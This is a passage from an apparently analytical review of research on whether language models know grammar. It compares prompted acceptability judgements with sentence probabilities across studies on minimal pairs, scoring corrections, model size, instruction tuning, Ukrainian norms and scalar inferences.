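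Written reasoning can introduce its own errors. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gives the example of asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes", where the position of "only" decides the answer. Models typically began by paraphrasing the sentences, and the paraphrase often obscured the deciding feature.

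The most pessimistic account of a newer model comes from *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025), which tested o3-mini-high, a model that reasons before it answers. In one test, the model correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected 3 of 5 grammatical ones, the opposite of older models' bias towards "yes". In another, which asked it to sort sentences into four levels of acceptability, it placed only 1 of 10 partly acceptable sentences correctly. It also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb.

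These results only weakly support the claim in the paper's title about what the model represents. One sentence labelled grammatical was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is something that can be won. Murphy and colleagues admit that the sample was small and that they had no scores from people. In the 2023 study, people did no better than chance on centre embedding. Every test also relied on prompted answers, which are weak evidence of what a model represents.

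### Whether models judge as people do

Neither group has shown that models judge sentences the way people do. ChatGPT-4's overall score was close to people's, but it did better than them only on grammatical sentences, and it changed its answers slightly more often (12.5% of the time, against 9.6%). A high score can't settle the question, because a model that is more accurate than people also differs from them in that respect.

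Rakshit and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings follow people's. They asked their 120 participants to rate seven sentences on a seven-point scale. The sentences were new versions of difficult types that Dentella's group had used, written in case models had seen the originals. On six of the seven, people's average rating conflicted with the linguists' label. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with people's, which could easily be chance with only seven sentences. When the prompt told it to answer as a linguist who studies language through its everyday use, the correlation rose to 0.89.

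In a third prompt, the researchers asked for the verdict of an expert in generative syntax, the school that treats a sentence as grammatical if formal rules can produce it, even if it sounds odd. With this prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, each matched the linguists' labels on five of the seven sentences. Linguists and other people also judge sentences differently, but a person usually belongs to only one group. GPT-4o could approximate either group's judgements, so its answer to a question about grammar depends partly on whose standard the prompt specifies.

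## What the probability of a sentence says about grammar

Direct measurement avoids the problem of whose standard a prompt specifies, but a sentence's probability doesn't measure whether it is grammatical. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Almost nobody would have said it before he did, yet English speakers recognise it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky also predicted that ranking word sequences of the same length by their statistical resemblance to English would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones mixed throughout the list.

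People's judgements of sentences also come in degrees. In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017) see this as a serious problem both for theories that classify every sentence as good or bad and for theories that treat grammaticality as a kind of probability.

Anyone who uses string probabilities as evidence about grammar therefore needs an argument that connects the two. Hu and colleagues give one in the 2025 paper that contains their strict definition of a minimal pair.

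### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues imagine that every string in a body of text began as a message in someone's mind. The writer usually puts the message into words correctly but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a string $s$ is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

$P(m)$ is the probability that a writer wants to express the message $m$. $g$ is 1 if the writer follows the rules of the language and 0 if the writer makes an error, so $P(g{=}0 \mid m)$ is the error rate for that message. $P(s \mid m, g)$ is the probability that the writer produces the string $s$, given $m$ and $g$. A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message.

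The analysis assumes that each message has exactly one correct wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages. It also assumes that errors are rare, that they are about equally common for all messages, and that a failed attempt usually stays close to the correct wording. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate, $K$ is the number of different errors a writer could make at each step, and $d$ is the number of errors that separate $s$ from the correct wording of $m$, then

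$$P(s \mid m) \approx (1-\epsilon)\left(\frac{\epsilon}{K}\right)^{d}$$

With an error rate of 0.02 and three possible errors, each error makes a string 150 times less likely.

### One moon or several

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of them are grammatical. Suppose that 70% of messages are about the moon, 29.8% are about a moon and 0.2% are about several moons, with the same error rate and number of errors as above. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the fact that people mostly talk about one moon.

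"The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", and two errors away from "A moon emerges". Its probability is

$$0.98 \times \left(\frac{0.7 + 0.002}{150} + \frac{0.298}{150^2}\right) \approx 0.0046$$

The same calculation for all eight strings gives:

| String | Grammatical | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | yes | 0.688 |
| A moon emerges | yes | 0.297 |
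| The moon emerge | no | 0.0046 |
| The moons emerges | no | 0.0046 |
| The moons emerge | yes | 0.0020 |
| A moon emerge | no | 0.0020 |
| A moons emerges | no | 0.0020 |
| A moons emerge | no | 0.00003 |

The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is more than twice as likely as the grammatical "The moons emerge", even though these imaginary writers know the rules perfectly and make an error in only one of every fifty messages. This is because the message about the moon is 350 times as common as the one about several moons, while an error divides a sentence's probability by only 150. When two sentences express the same message, the grammatical one is more likely. "The moon emerges" is about 150 times as likely as "The moon emerge". GPT-2, a small model from 2019, also gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

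### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese. They used four base models: GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and two smaller models for Chinese.

The first prediction is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair are correlated across pairs, because both depend on how likely the shared message is. The correlation should be weaker when the two sentences differ more in meaning. To measure that difference, the researchers used a separate model to represent each sentence as a list of numbers and calculated the distance between the two lists. Both parts of the prediction held in both languages.

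This result is less impressive than it sounds. The sentences in a pair share most of their words, so a program that used only word frequencies would also produce a strong correlation. The result does refute the idea that a model's probabilities depend only on grammaticality, because all ungrammatical strings would then have about the same tiny probability.

The second prediction, which is less likely to hold by chance, is that the difference in log probability between the two sentences in a pair should match the difference in how acceptable people find them. Taking the difference cancels out the effect of the message the sentences share. The English sentences came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook, and people had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues first removed the pairs whose wording differed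 most, including one that matched a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

The two differences correlated, so errors that people found worse also tended to lower the probability more. The 2024 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* lacked this evidence about degrees of acceptability. In English, the correlation again weakened as the paired sentences differed more in meaning, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese. There were only 213 Chinese pairs, and Hu and colleagues suggest that their measure of meaning may also have been worse for Chinese.

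The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones poorly when all the sentences are pooled instead of compared in pairs. The researchers measured separation by the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, known as AUC. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Neither English model exceeded 0.75 with any of the five scoring methods, though both picked the right sentence in about 80% of pairs.

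*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reports a wider gap for Dutch. Gemma-2-9B, scored by its average log probability per token, was right on 86% of minimal pairs but had an AUC of only 0.63 on the same sentences. On a Russian collection of single sentences, four models had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.47, so the unacceptable sentences tended to score slightly higher than the acceptable ones. This is consistent with the message-and-error analysis if the unacceptable sentences in a collection happen to express more probable messages.

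### The demand for a single cut-off

Leivada and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the poor separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They argue that if probability reflected knowledge of grammar, there should be some cut-off with the grammatical sentences above it and the ungrammatical ones below.

No cut-off in raw probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings, whatever a model has learned. Suppose an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a million. At most a million strings can be at least that likely, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Grammatical sentences can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them, and all but at most a million must be less likely than the ungrammatical string.

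That argument relies on very long sentences, but the problem is just as real for short ones. For a good sentence with message $m_1$ and a bad sentence that is one error away from expressing $m_2$, the analysis gives

$$\log P(\text{good}) - \log P(\text{bad}) \approx \log P(m_1) - \log P(m_2) + \log \frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

The last term is the reward for being grammatical, which is about 5.0 with the numbers in the moon example. The two sentences in a minimal pair have the same message, so their log probabilities differ only by this reward. In a pool of unrelated sentences, differences between the messages can easily change the log probability by more than 5.0. A single extra word with a probability of 0.005 lowers it by 5.3, more than the reward. Even among the eight moon strings, any cut-off low enough to accept "The moons emerge" also accepts two ungrammatical strings.

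Hu and colleagues admit that the overlap seems odd, since language models almost never write ungrammatical sentences. The moon example helps explain it. The three grammatical strings together have almost 99% of the probability, so a program that drew strings at random from this distribution would nearly always write a grammatical one, but it would rarely write "The moons emerge". A model can likewise put nearly all its probability on grammatical sentences while most individual grammatical sentences remain very unlikely.

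I think this reply defeats the inference from "no cut-off" to "no grammar".

But it gives no evidence of grammar, because a model that had learned no grammar would also separate the sentences badly. The third prediction is also loose, since the theory guarantees only that the AUC for a pool of minimal pairs is above 0.5. And Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, which a raw probability doesn't allow. Some researchers now look for that ability in a model's internal activations. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains probes on unlikely grammatical and likely ungrammatical sentences to check that the probes aren't just detecting probability.

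### Where the assumptions fail

Error rates vary with the message. *Implicit Representations* gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People often make this kind of mistake because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb, and they are almost certainly more likely to produce this sentence than a correct but elaborate one about how rusty the key was. A high error rate narrows the gap in probability between the correct and incorrect sentences in a matched pair. But a model that had learned writers' habits perfectly would give the incorrect sentence the higher probability only when writers made the error more often than they avoided it.

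A more serious problem arises when an ungrammatical string is close to a likely message. In the table, the ungrammatical "The moons emerges" has a higher probability (0.0046) than "The moons emerge" (0.0020), even though the pair looks like an ideal test of verb agreement because only the verb changes. The ungrammatical string is also one error away from "The moon emerges", and with these numbers there is a 99% chance that a writer who produced it meant the single moon.

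Hu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that a sentence has no close neighbours with much more likely messages, and that the neighbourhoods of different minimal pairs are similar in this respect. Their own example doesn't fully fit this. They count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, including this one, but their definition requires the bad string to be a likely failed attempt to express the good string's message. A bad string can meet that condition for only one message, so the five bad strings can form at most five pairs. Changing a single word therefore doesn't guarantee that the message stays the same. Adding "two" before "moons" would help, because someone writing about one moon is unlikely to write "The two moons emerges" by mistake.

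Some pairs in published test sets have a related weakness. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) cites a BLiMP pair in which "All convertibles weren't there existing" is labeled acceptable and "There weren't all convertibles existing" is labeled unacceptable. It is hard to tell what the first sentence means, let alone whether the second was meant to say the same thing.

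Assuming that each message has only one wording is mostly a convenience, but it makes $P(m)$ depend on style as well as content. A clumsy but correct sentence counts as an unlikely message, and different wordings of the same thought split the probability between them, as they also do in some multiple-choice tests.

### Correcting for length and rare words

Researchers often adjust the log probability to reduce the influence of length and word frequency. The simplest adjustment, MeanLP, divides it by the number of tokens, $|s|$. PenLP uses a gentler penalty, in which Ide and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8. SLOR first subtracts the log probability that the sentence would have if each word's probability depended only on how common it is, written $P_u$:

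$$\text{MeanLP} = \frac{\log P(s)}{|s|} \qquad \text{PenLP} = \frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\frac{5+|s|}{5+1}\right)^{\alpha}} \qquad \text{SLOR} = \frac{\log P(s) - \log P_u(s)}{|s|}$$

Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much more likely each word is, on average, given the words before it than given its frequency alone. A sentence therefore doesn't score lower just because it contains a rare word such as "colorless".

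The choice of score can change which sentence in a pair rates higher. Suppose the grammatical sentence has six tokens and a log probability of −24, and the ungrammatical one has eight tokens and a log probability of −28. The raw log probability is higher for the grammatical sentence, but MeanLP is higher for the ungrammatical one (−3.5 against −4.0). PenLP is again higher for the grammatical one (−14.8 against −15.1). A single wrong word can cause this difference in length if it splits into several tokens. The later tokens are nearly certain once the first has appeared, so they raise the average without making the sentence more grammatical.

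In the pooled test, MeanLP and SLOR consistently separated the sentences better than the other scores did, though still poorly. On minimal pairs, however, Ide and colleagues found that averaging lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on BLiMP and by 9 to 11 points on CLiMP, a similar test in Chinese. Correcting for length removes a lot of noise when the sentences are unrelated, because their lengths vary greatly, but it can do more harm than good when they form a pair of similar length.

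No adjustment has proved best everywhere. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes SLOR as the most robust score in early work that compared models with human ratings, but PenLP as the best for later models. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR did badly with its models. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), adding MeanLP and PenLP to the raw log probability improved predictions of which sentence people would choose by only 0.95% on average and did not change the ranking of the models. SLOR is hard to calculate for most current models because it needs word frequencies from training data that companies seldom release. Hu and colleagues estimated the frequencies from a public sample of web text, and Ide and colleagues left SLOR out.

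### Telling the model that the test is about grammar

Ide and colleagues also tried to direct the model's predictions towards grammar. In one method, they put each sentence after the line "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and measured the probability of the whole text. In another, they asked about each sentence separately and calculated the probability of "Yes" as a share of "Yes" and "No" combined. The sentence with the higher share counted as the model's choice. These are some of their accuracies on BLiMP, in percent:

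| Method | Llama-3-70B, base | Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | Qwen2-57B, base | Qwen2-57B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 79.6 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| MeanLP | 77.1 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 |
| Log probability with opening line | 84.4 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
| Choice between A and B | 77.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Share of "Yes" | 73.6 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

Adding the opening line improved on the plain log probability for every model in both languages. Under the message-and-error analysis, the line may help by making errors less likely in the text that follows, which increases the probability advantage of grammatical sentences.

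The "Yes" scores are harder to reconcile with Hu and Levy's claim that prompts underestimate what models know. Two of them are slightly above the 88.6% that people scored by majority vote. The scoring method may partly explain these results, because comparing the two "Yes" shares removes the general lean towards "Yes" that lowered models' scores in Hu and Levy's test. The models were also newer, so the change in scoring may not be the only reason. The advantage didn't carry over to Chinese, where the plain log probability beat the "Yes" share in five of six cases.

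For most models, the two best methods had different strengths. The "Yes" share did better on verb agreement and reflexive pronouns, while the log probability with the opening line did better on quantifiers and on sentences with omitted words. When Ide and colleagues combined the two methods by voting, Qwen2 reached 90.2% accuracy. It would be surprising for each method to do better on different constructions if one were just a noisier measure of the same knowledge.

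Both had trouble when the two sentences contained the same words, as in "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Average accuracy was 71.6% on such pairs and 87.9% on the rest. People's accuracy also fell, but only from 89.7% to 83.1%. Ide and colleagues suspect that the models are not sensitive enough to word order. Vocabulary can't distinguish the sentences in these pairs, so some of the success on other pairs may come from differences in vocabulary rather than from the rule under test.

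## How the comparison changes with model size, training and material

Prompts did much better in Ide and colleagues' study than in Hu and Levy's, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show why. Other researchers have varied the model's size, its training or the kind of sentence.

### Task demands in children and models

Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a spoken test would miss what they know. Hu and Frank call such obstacles task demands, a term from developmental psychology for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a task demand, because the child must also understand the story, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

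Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hurt weak models more than strong ones. This isn't obvious, since a weak model might do equally badly on every version of a test. They compared a more demanding method with a less demanding one for four abilities:

| Ability | Example | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Complete a grid of digits that follows a pattern | The model writes the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of a fixed set of answers |
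| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat? | The model writes the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer ($1.50) and the tempting one ($3) |
| Word prediction | Predict the last word of a passage | Ask what word comes next, then measure the probability of the right word | Measure the probability of the right word straight after the passage |
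| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" against "Rachelle had bought that chairs" | Ask which sentence is more grammatically correct, 1 or 2 | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

For analogy and reflective reasoning, both methods use the same probabilities after the same problem. Writing the answer is a harder test than comparing it with a set of wrong answers, because the right answer must be more probable than every other string the model could produce. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20, each wrong answer in the set 0.05, and some irrelevant string 0.30. The model passes the comparison, but its most likely output is the irrelevant string.

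The size of this advantage depends on how difficult the wrong options are. West and colleagues found in 2024 that models were often better at producing answers than at choosing them. Hu and Frank think this may be because that study used deliberately difficult wrong options.

### Size and training time

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the three abilities scored by accuracy, they measured the gap between methods in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A gap in percentage points automatically shrinks as the better score approaches 100%, and log odds correct for this by stretching the ends of the scale. A rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to the log odds, more than the 0.41 added by a rise from 50% to 60%.

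The gap tended to be smaller in larger models for all four abilities. This effect was statistically significant for analogy and word prediction, only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046), and not significant for reflective reasoning, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer.

Pythia and OLMo didn't fit the pattern well. The gap barely changed with size in Pythia, which was trained on about a tenth as much text as the other families. On grammar, it barely changed in OLMo either, and models in both families scored close to chance when prompted. If even the largest model in a family can't answer the prompted question, its results can't show where the gap would start to close.

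Hu and Frank also tested ten saved versions of a single model, OLMo 7B, from different points in its training, to look at the effect of training separately. The log probability of the right word rose quickly and then levelled off when they measured it directly, but kept rising for much longer when they asked for the word in a prompt. The less demanding method also showed improvement earlier on analogy, so a researcher who used only the more demanding tests would conclude that both abilities developed later than they did.

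### How large the gap is

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, give figures for newer models. They used minimal pairs that test verb and participle agreement in 101 languages, and asked in English which of two sentences was correct, 1 or 2. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, direct accuracy was higher than prompted accuracy by these amounts in the seven languages with the most text on the web:

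| Gemma 3 version | 1 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.3 points | 7.0 points |
| Instruction-tuned | 22.8 points | 3.8 points |

No score can exceed 100%, so a gap of 47.3 points means the smallest base model scored at most 52.7% when prompted. Its answers were close to useless even though its sentence probabilities were nearly always right. A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain why the gap narrows, because it also narrows in log odds. The gap is about 1.9 for the largest base model and would be about 3.6 for the smallest if the smallest model's prompted score was exactly 50%.

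A smaller gap doesn't have to mean better answers. In the largest models, instruction tuning roughly halved the gap by lowering the direct score, while the prompted score barely changed. The base model scored 98.6% directly, which puts its prompted score at 91.6%. The tuned model scored 95.2% directly, which puts its prompted score at about 91.4%.

A small gap can also mean that the model has little knowledge for either method to detect. In the 36 languages with the least text, the tuned Gemma 3 models had a gap of only 3.5 points at the smallest size and 4.7 at the largest. But even the largest model scored only 61.7% when measured directly, so its prompted score couldn't fall much further without reaching chance.

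Chen and Jumelet showed each pair in only one order, with the correct sentence first in about half of them. A strong bias towards one label can still outweigh a weak preference for the correct sentence, so part of the gap they measured may come from position bias.

### Emphasis, where prompts win

Pasternak found the clearest cases in which prompting did better than measuring probabilities. The test used 282 pairs like the one about Phil and the senator, in which the context determines which word should be stressed. In another item, a pub serves drinks only at the bar. "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" follows from this, but stressing "drinks" instead would mean that the bar serves nothing but drinks, which doesn't follow.

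Pasternak marked the stress in eight ways, one using capitals and the others using bold, italics, underlining and similar formatting, written in the codes that web pages and chat programs use. The 17 models were all instruction-tuned, had 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters, and came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

Direct measurement beat chance in every model. It also beat both kinds of prompt in the smaller models, as expected from Hu and Frank's results. Forced choice improved with size and generally did better than yes-or-no questions about single sentences. Pasternak tried two wordings of the forced choice, which gives 34 comparisons with direct measurement, and forced choice was significantly better in five. One of the five was for Qwen3.5 27B, and the other four, with much wider margins, were for the three largest Gemma 4 models. The highest score was 95.3%, for Gemma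 4 31B with forced choice.

Some words are more likely to be stressed regardless of context, and a model could use this to answer correctly without understanding the item. When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the items contain some of this bias. Scores were much higher with the contexts included.

Pasternak's proposed explanation is that chat models rarely produce emphasis nobody asked for. Nothing in the contexts was in bold or capitals, so a reply with one word in bold was unlikely even when the stress was on the right word. In a forced choice, the emphasis is already in the text the model receives, and the model can compare the two sentences. Pasternak likens this to the difference between understanding a sentence and producing one.

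This explanation works only if the penalty for emphasis varies with its position, for reasons unrelated to the context. Both sentences in a pair contain one emphasised word, so if a model made emphasis a hundred times less likely wherever it fell, both probabilities would fall by the same factor and the comparison would not change. The penalty could well vary, for example if the model's training data contained far more bold nouns than bold verbs.

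To test the explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual formatting with random symbols, as in "Lucy only \$:#swam#:\$ yesterday". If direct measurement does worse because the sentences are unlikely outputs, these stranger sentences should lower its score more than they lower the forced-choice score. They did in nearly every model, and forced choice was now significantly better in 12 of the 34 comparisons. Direct measurement had often started from a higher score and so had more room to drop, but the difference remained after a statistical correction for this. Direct measurement still beat chance in every model, so what the models had learned about stress wasn't limited to familiar formatting.

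### What instruction tuning does to sentence probabilities

The random symbols show that the material matters, but they don't explain why forced choice was so far ahead in Gemma 4 with ordinary formatting. Pasternak tested no base models, so instruction tuning could be responsible. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, compared base and tuned models on English pairs built like those in BLiMP. They scored the prompts by comparing the share of "Yes" for the two sentences, as Ide and colleagues had done. Their results for Gemma 4 31B, and those of Chen and Jumelet, involve no emphasis at all:

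| Test | Version | Direct accuracy | Prompted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in 101 languages | Base | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| English BLiMP constructions | Base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |

After tuning, the prompted score on the agreement test was 2 points lower and the direct score was more than 9 points lower, so prompting came out ahead. One of the English pairs contrasts "Many details remain to be worked out, but we will keep you advised" with a version that has "remains" instead of "remain". The base model gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, and the tuned model did the reverse. The tuned model probably has not forgotten how to make a verb agree with its subject, since it scores 88.3% on yes-or-no questions about English grammar.

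Gemma 4 is an extreme case. In the largest models of the other five families that Chen and Jumelet tested, tuning lowered direct accuracy by between 1.0 and 4.7 points. White and Arase's figures show a small rise for Llama-3.1-70B, from 75.3% to 76.4%, although they write that tuning consistently lowered direct accuracy. Qwen3.5 had the smallest loss in the agreement test, and in that family forced choice beat direct measurement in only one of Pasternak's 12 comparisons. This is what we would expect if Pasternak's largest margins came partly from how Google's tuning changed sentence probabilities.

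The input format may explain some of the drop from base to tuned models. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text but put the sentences for tuned models inside the chat format, with no instruction, so both the model and its input changed. In Pasternak's random-symbol experiment, each model and its format stayed the same, so a change in model or format cannot explain why direct measurement lost more than forced choice.

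### Rare words

If direct measurement fails whenever a sentence is an unlikely output, it should also fail on sentences with rare words. White and Arase built versions of all 67 BLiMP constructions with common words and with very rare ones, which occur less than once in six million words. A rare-word pair might contrast "Splicers weren't readjusted" with "Splicers weren't flounced", which is wrong because "flounce" doesn't normally take an object.

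Rare words made the sentences far less probable but had little effect on the comparisons. Direct accuracy in the seven base models was 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with the rarest words than with common ones. Yes-or-no accuracy fell more, by 1.6 to 4.5 points, in the six base models that could do the task. These results count against a broad version of Pasternak's claim, that prompting works better than direct measurement on any material a model rarely generates. They don't refute the narrower claim about emphasis, because White and Arase used no forced choice and a rare noun is unusual in a different way from a string of symbols.

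The two methods also revealed different weaknesses. On pairs that depend on whether a verb can drop its object, yes-or-no accuracy fell by 14.4 points with the rarest words, while direct accuracy fell by only 1.6. But direct accuracy started about 20 points lower, so it had less room to fall. Some of the decline came from the test items. On eight constructions where model accuracy had declined, three English speakers answered "cannot decide" for 16% of the common-word pairs and 33% of the rarest-word pairs, often because they didn't know a word.

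### Usage and the norm in Ukrainian

Most tests of agreement don't separate what people write from what grammar books prescribe, because the two usually coincide. In Ukrainian they differ more often. For example, a speaker calling someone named Oleh should say "Olezhe", using the vocative, the case for addressing people, but many people just say "Oleh". Ukrainian also has many phrases copied from Russian that usage guides reject and people use anyway.

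*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models with up to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 minimal pairs, each with one sentence that followed the published norm and one that broke it. Subject–verb agreement served as a control because models handle it well. Averaged over the models, direct accuracy was 0.951 on the control and 0.153 on the vocative. Guessing would give 0.5, so the models systematically gave higher probability to the vocative form that the norm rejects.

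Vocative forms have slightly more tokens, which lowers their probability, but this explains only part of the result. Dividing by the number of tokens raised the average to 0.323, still well below chance, and lowered the scores for every other type of pair.

Further training on Ukrainian text greatly improved scores on the vocative. One 12-billion-parameter base model's direct score rose from 0.27 to 0.56, or to 0.95 with the correction for length. The training helped much less where the rejected form is common in Ukrainian writing. For "to raise a question", the guides prescribe *porushyty pytannia*, but journalists routinely write *pidniaty pytannia*. Models without extra Ukrainian training preferred the prescribed phrase in 16% of cases, and models with it in 25%. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that models make more errors when the rejected form is more common. They give no frequency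 counts, but the message-and-error analysis predicts the same pattern for errors that most people make.

A low direct score on the vocative therefore doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the norm. The best evidence comes from Lapa, an instruction-tuned model with extra Ukrainian training. Its direct accuracy on the vocative was 58%. When prompted in Ukrainian to choose the sentence that followed the norms of the standard language, it scored 98.6% over all the pairs, with only 20 errors. Even if all 20 were on vocative pairs, it got 280 of the 300 vocative pairs right.

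Most of the other models showed no such ability. The average prompted score on the vocative was 0.325, so models asked about the norm usually didn't give it.

### Order consistency

Babarytskyi and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the two log differences, or margins, as Song and colleagues did. They also reported order consistency, which is the share of the $N$ pairs on which the margin $m$ in favour of the normative sentence has the same sign in both orders, so that the model picks the same sentence both times:

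$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn} m_i^{(1)} = \operatorname{sgn} m_i^{(2)}\big]$$

A model that picked labels at random would have a consistency of about 0.5. Ten of the 19 models were below 0.05, meaning they nearly always chose the same label regardless of the sentences' content. The base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had the third-highest prompted accuracy, 0.846, but a consistency of only 0.192.

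The 0.846 can't be an illusion created by position bias, as Babarytskyi and colleagues take it to be, because averaging over the two orders removes a bias that is equally strong in both. A model that responded only to position would score about 50%. A model can reach 84.6% only if its answer probabilities shift with the content of the sentences, usually towards the right answer. That shift may come from something other than a grasp of the norm, such as how familiar each sentence is.

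This model's consistency is too low for anyone to trust its written answers. When a model changes its choice after a swap, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets half marks for that pair. The last column of the table, calculated on this basis, shows how often each model would be right if it always gave the more probable label.

| Model (12 billion parameters) | Accuracy with margins averaged | Order consistency | Accuracy of the more probable label |
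|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, base | 84.6% | 0.19 | 60% |
| Lapa, base | 75.8% | 0.00 | 50% |
| Lapa, instruction-tuned | 98.6% | 0.57 | 78% |

The answer probabilities of all three models contain useful information, but a single answer from the base version of Lapa does not.

Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute high consistency to instruction tuning rather than size, because all four models above their threshold of 0.6 were tuned and no base model reached 0.2. But size clearly mattered among the tuned models. The four above the threshold had 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, while those with 1 billion to 3 billion had consistencies between 0.00 and 0.46. Large base models can also be consistent. The 27-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 scored 91.6% on agreement in the best-resourced languages when it saw each pair in only one order. If that order was effectively random, the model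 must have been consistent on at least about 83% of the pairs, since full marks on those and half marks on the other 17% would give 91.5%.

Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the two methods pair by pair for the four models above the threshold. Three showed no significant difference. The fourth, a tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, scored slightly higher with direct measurement (76.6%) than with prompting (73.1%).

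Because their hardware was limited, the researchers loaded these four models in a compressed (quantised) form that stores each parameter in four bits. They didn't measure how much this changed the probabilities, and it may have affected one method more than the other. They also used a single question template, with Cyrillic letters as labels and no solved examples. A different template might have produced much higher consistency, so the figures shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of the models.

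### Scalar inferences

Someone who hears "The movie is good" may infer that it isn't excellent, because the speaker could have said "excellent" instead. Linguists call this a scalar inference. People draw it more readily for some word pairs than for others. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", but "warm" only weakly suggests "not hot".

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three Flan-T5 and three Qwen2 models on 60 such word pairs, with 100 sentences for each. For direct measurement, Cho compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The prompts asked whether one sentence followed from the other, or which of two sentences followed. Prompting mostly scored higher than direct measurement, the reverse of Hu and Levy's result. The two methods' preferences were only weakly correlated,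 with most coefficients between about 0.10 and 0.25 and some below zero.

The direct comparison is biased against the models in two ways. The sentence that counts as correct has an extra word, "not", which tends to lower its probability. More importantly, speakers rarely spell out what they have just implied, so a model could draw the inference correctly and still give a low probability to a text that then states it. The direct method measures how likely the sentence is as a continuation, while the prompt tests whether the model judges it to be a valid conclusion.

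In the forced choice, the correct sentence was always option 1, and Cho reports no test with the order swapped. A model that always answered "1" would therefore score 100% on every word pair. The Qwen2 results are consistent with this, because several scores were close to 100% and, in seven of the nine combinations of Qwen2 model and prompt, accuracy showed no trend across the 60 word pairs, although people's inferences vary a great deal across them.

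The yes-or-no version is better evidence because it compares the probability of "Yes" for the two candidate sentences, which removes the effect of a general bias towards "Yes". Prompts mostly did better there too, though direct measurement did slightly better than some prompts for the smaller Flan-T5 models. Cho concludes that neither method gives a stable measure of this ability. The result also supports Hu and Levy's remark that some questions are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities.

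### Which variables explain the pattern

Size is the best-supported explanation of why prompted scores catch up, because the gap narrows with size within several model families. Even within a family, though, size isn't fully separate from training. In Hu and Frank's study, the larger Gemma model was trained on three times as much text as the smaller one. The Llama-2 models are a cleaner comparison because they were all trained on the same amount. Saved versions of OLMo show that more training can also narrow the gap without a change in size.

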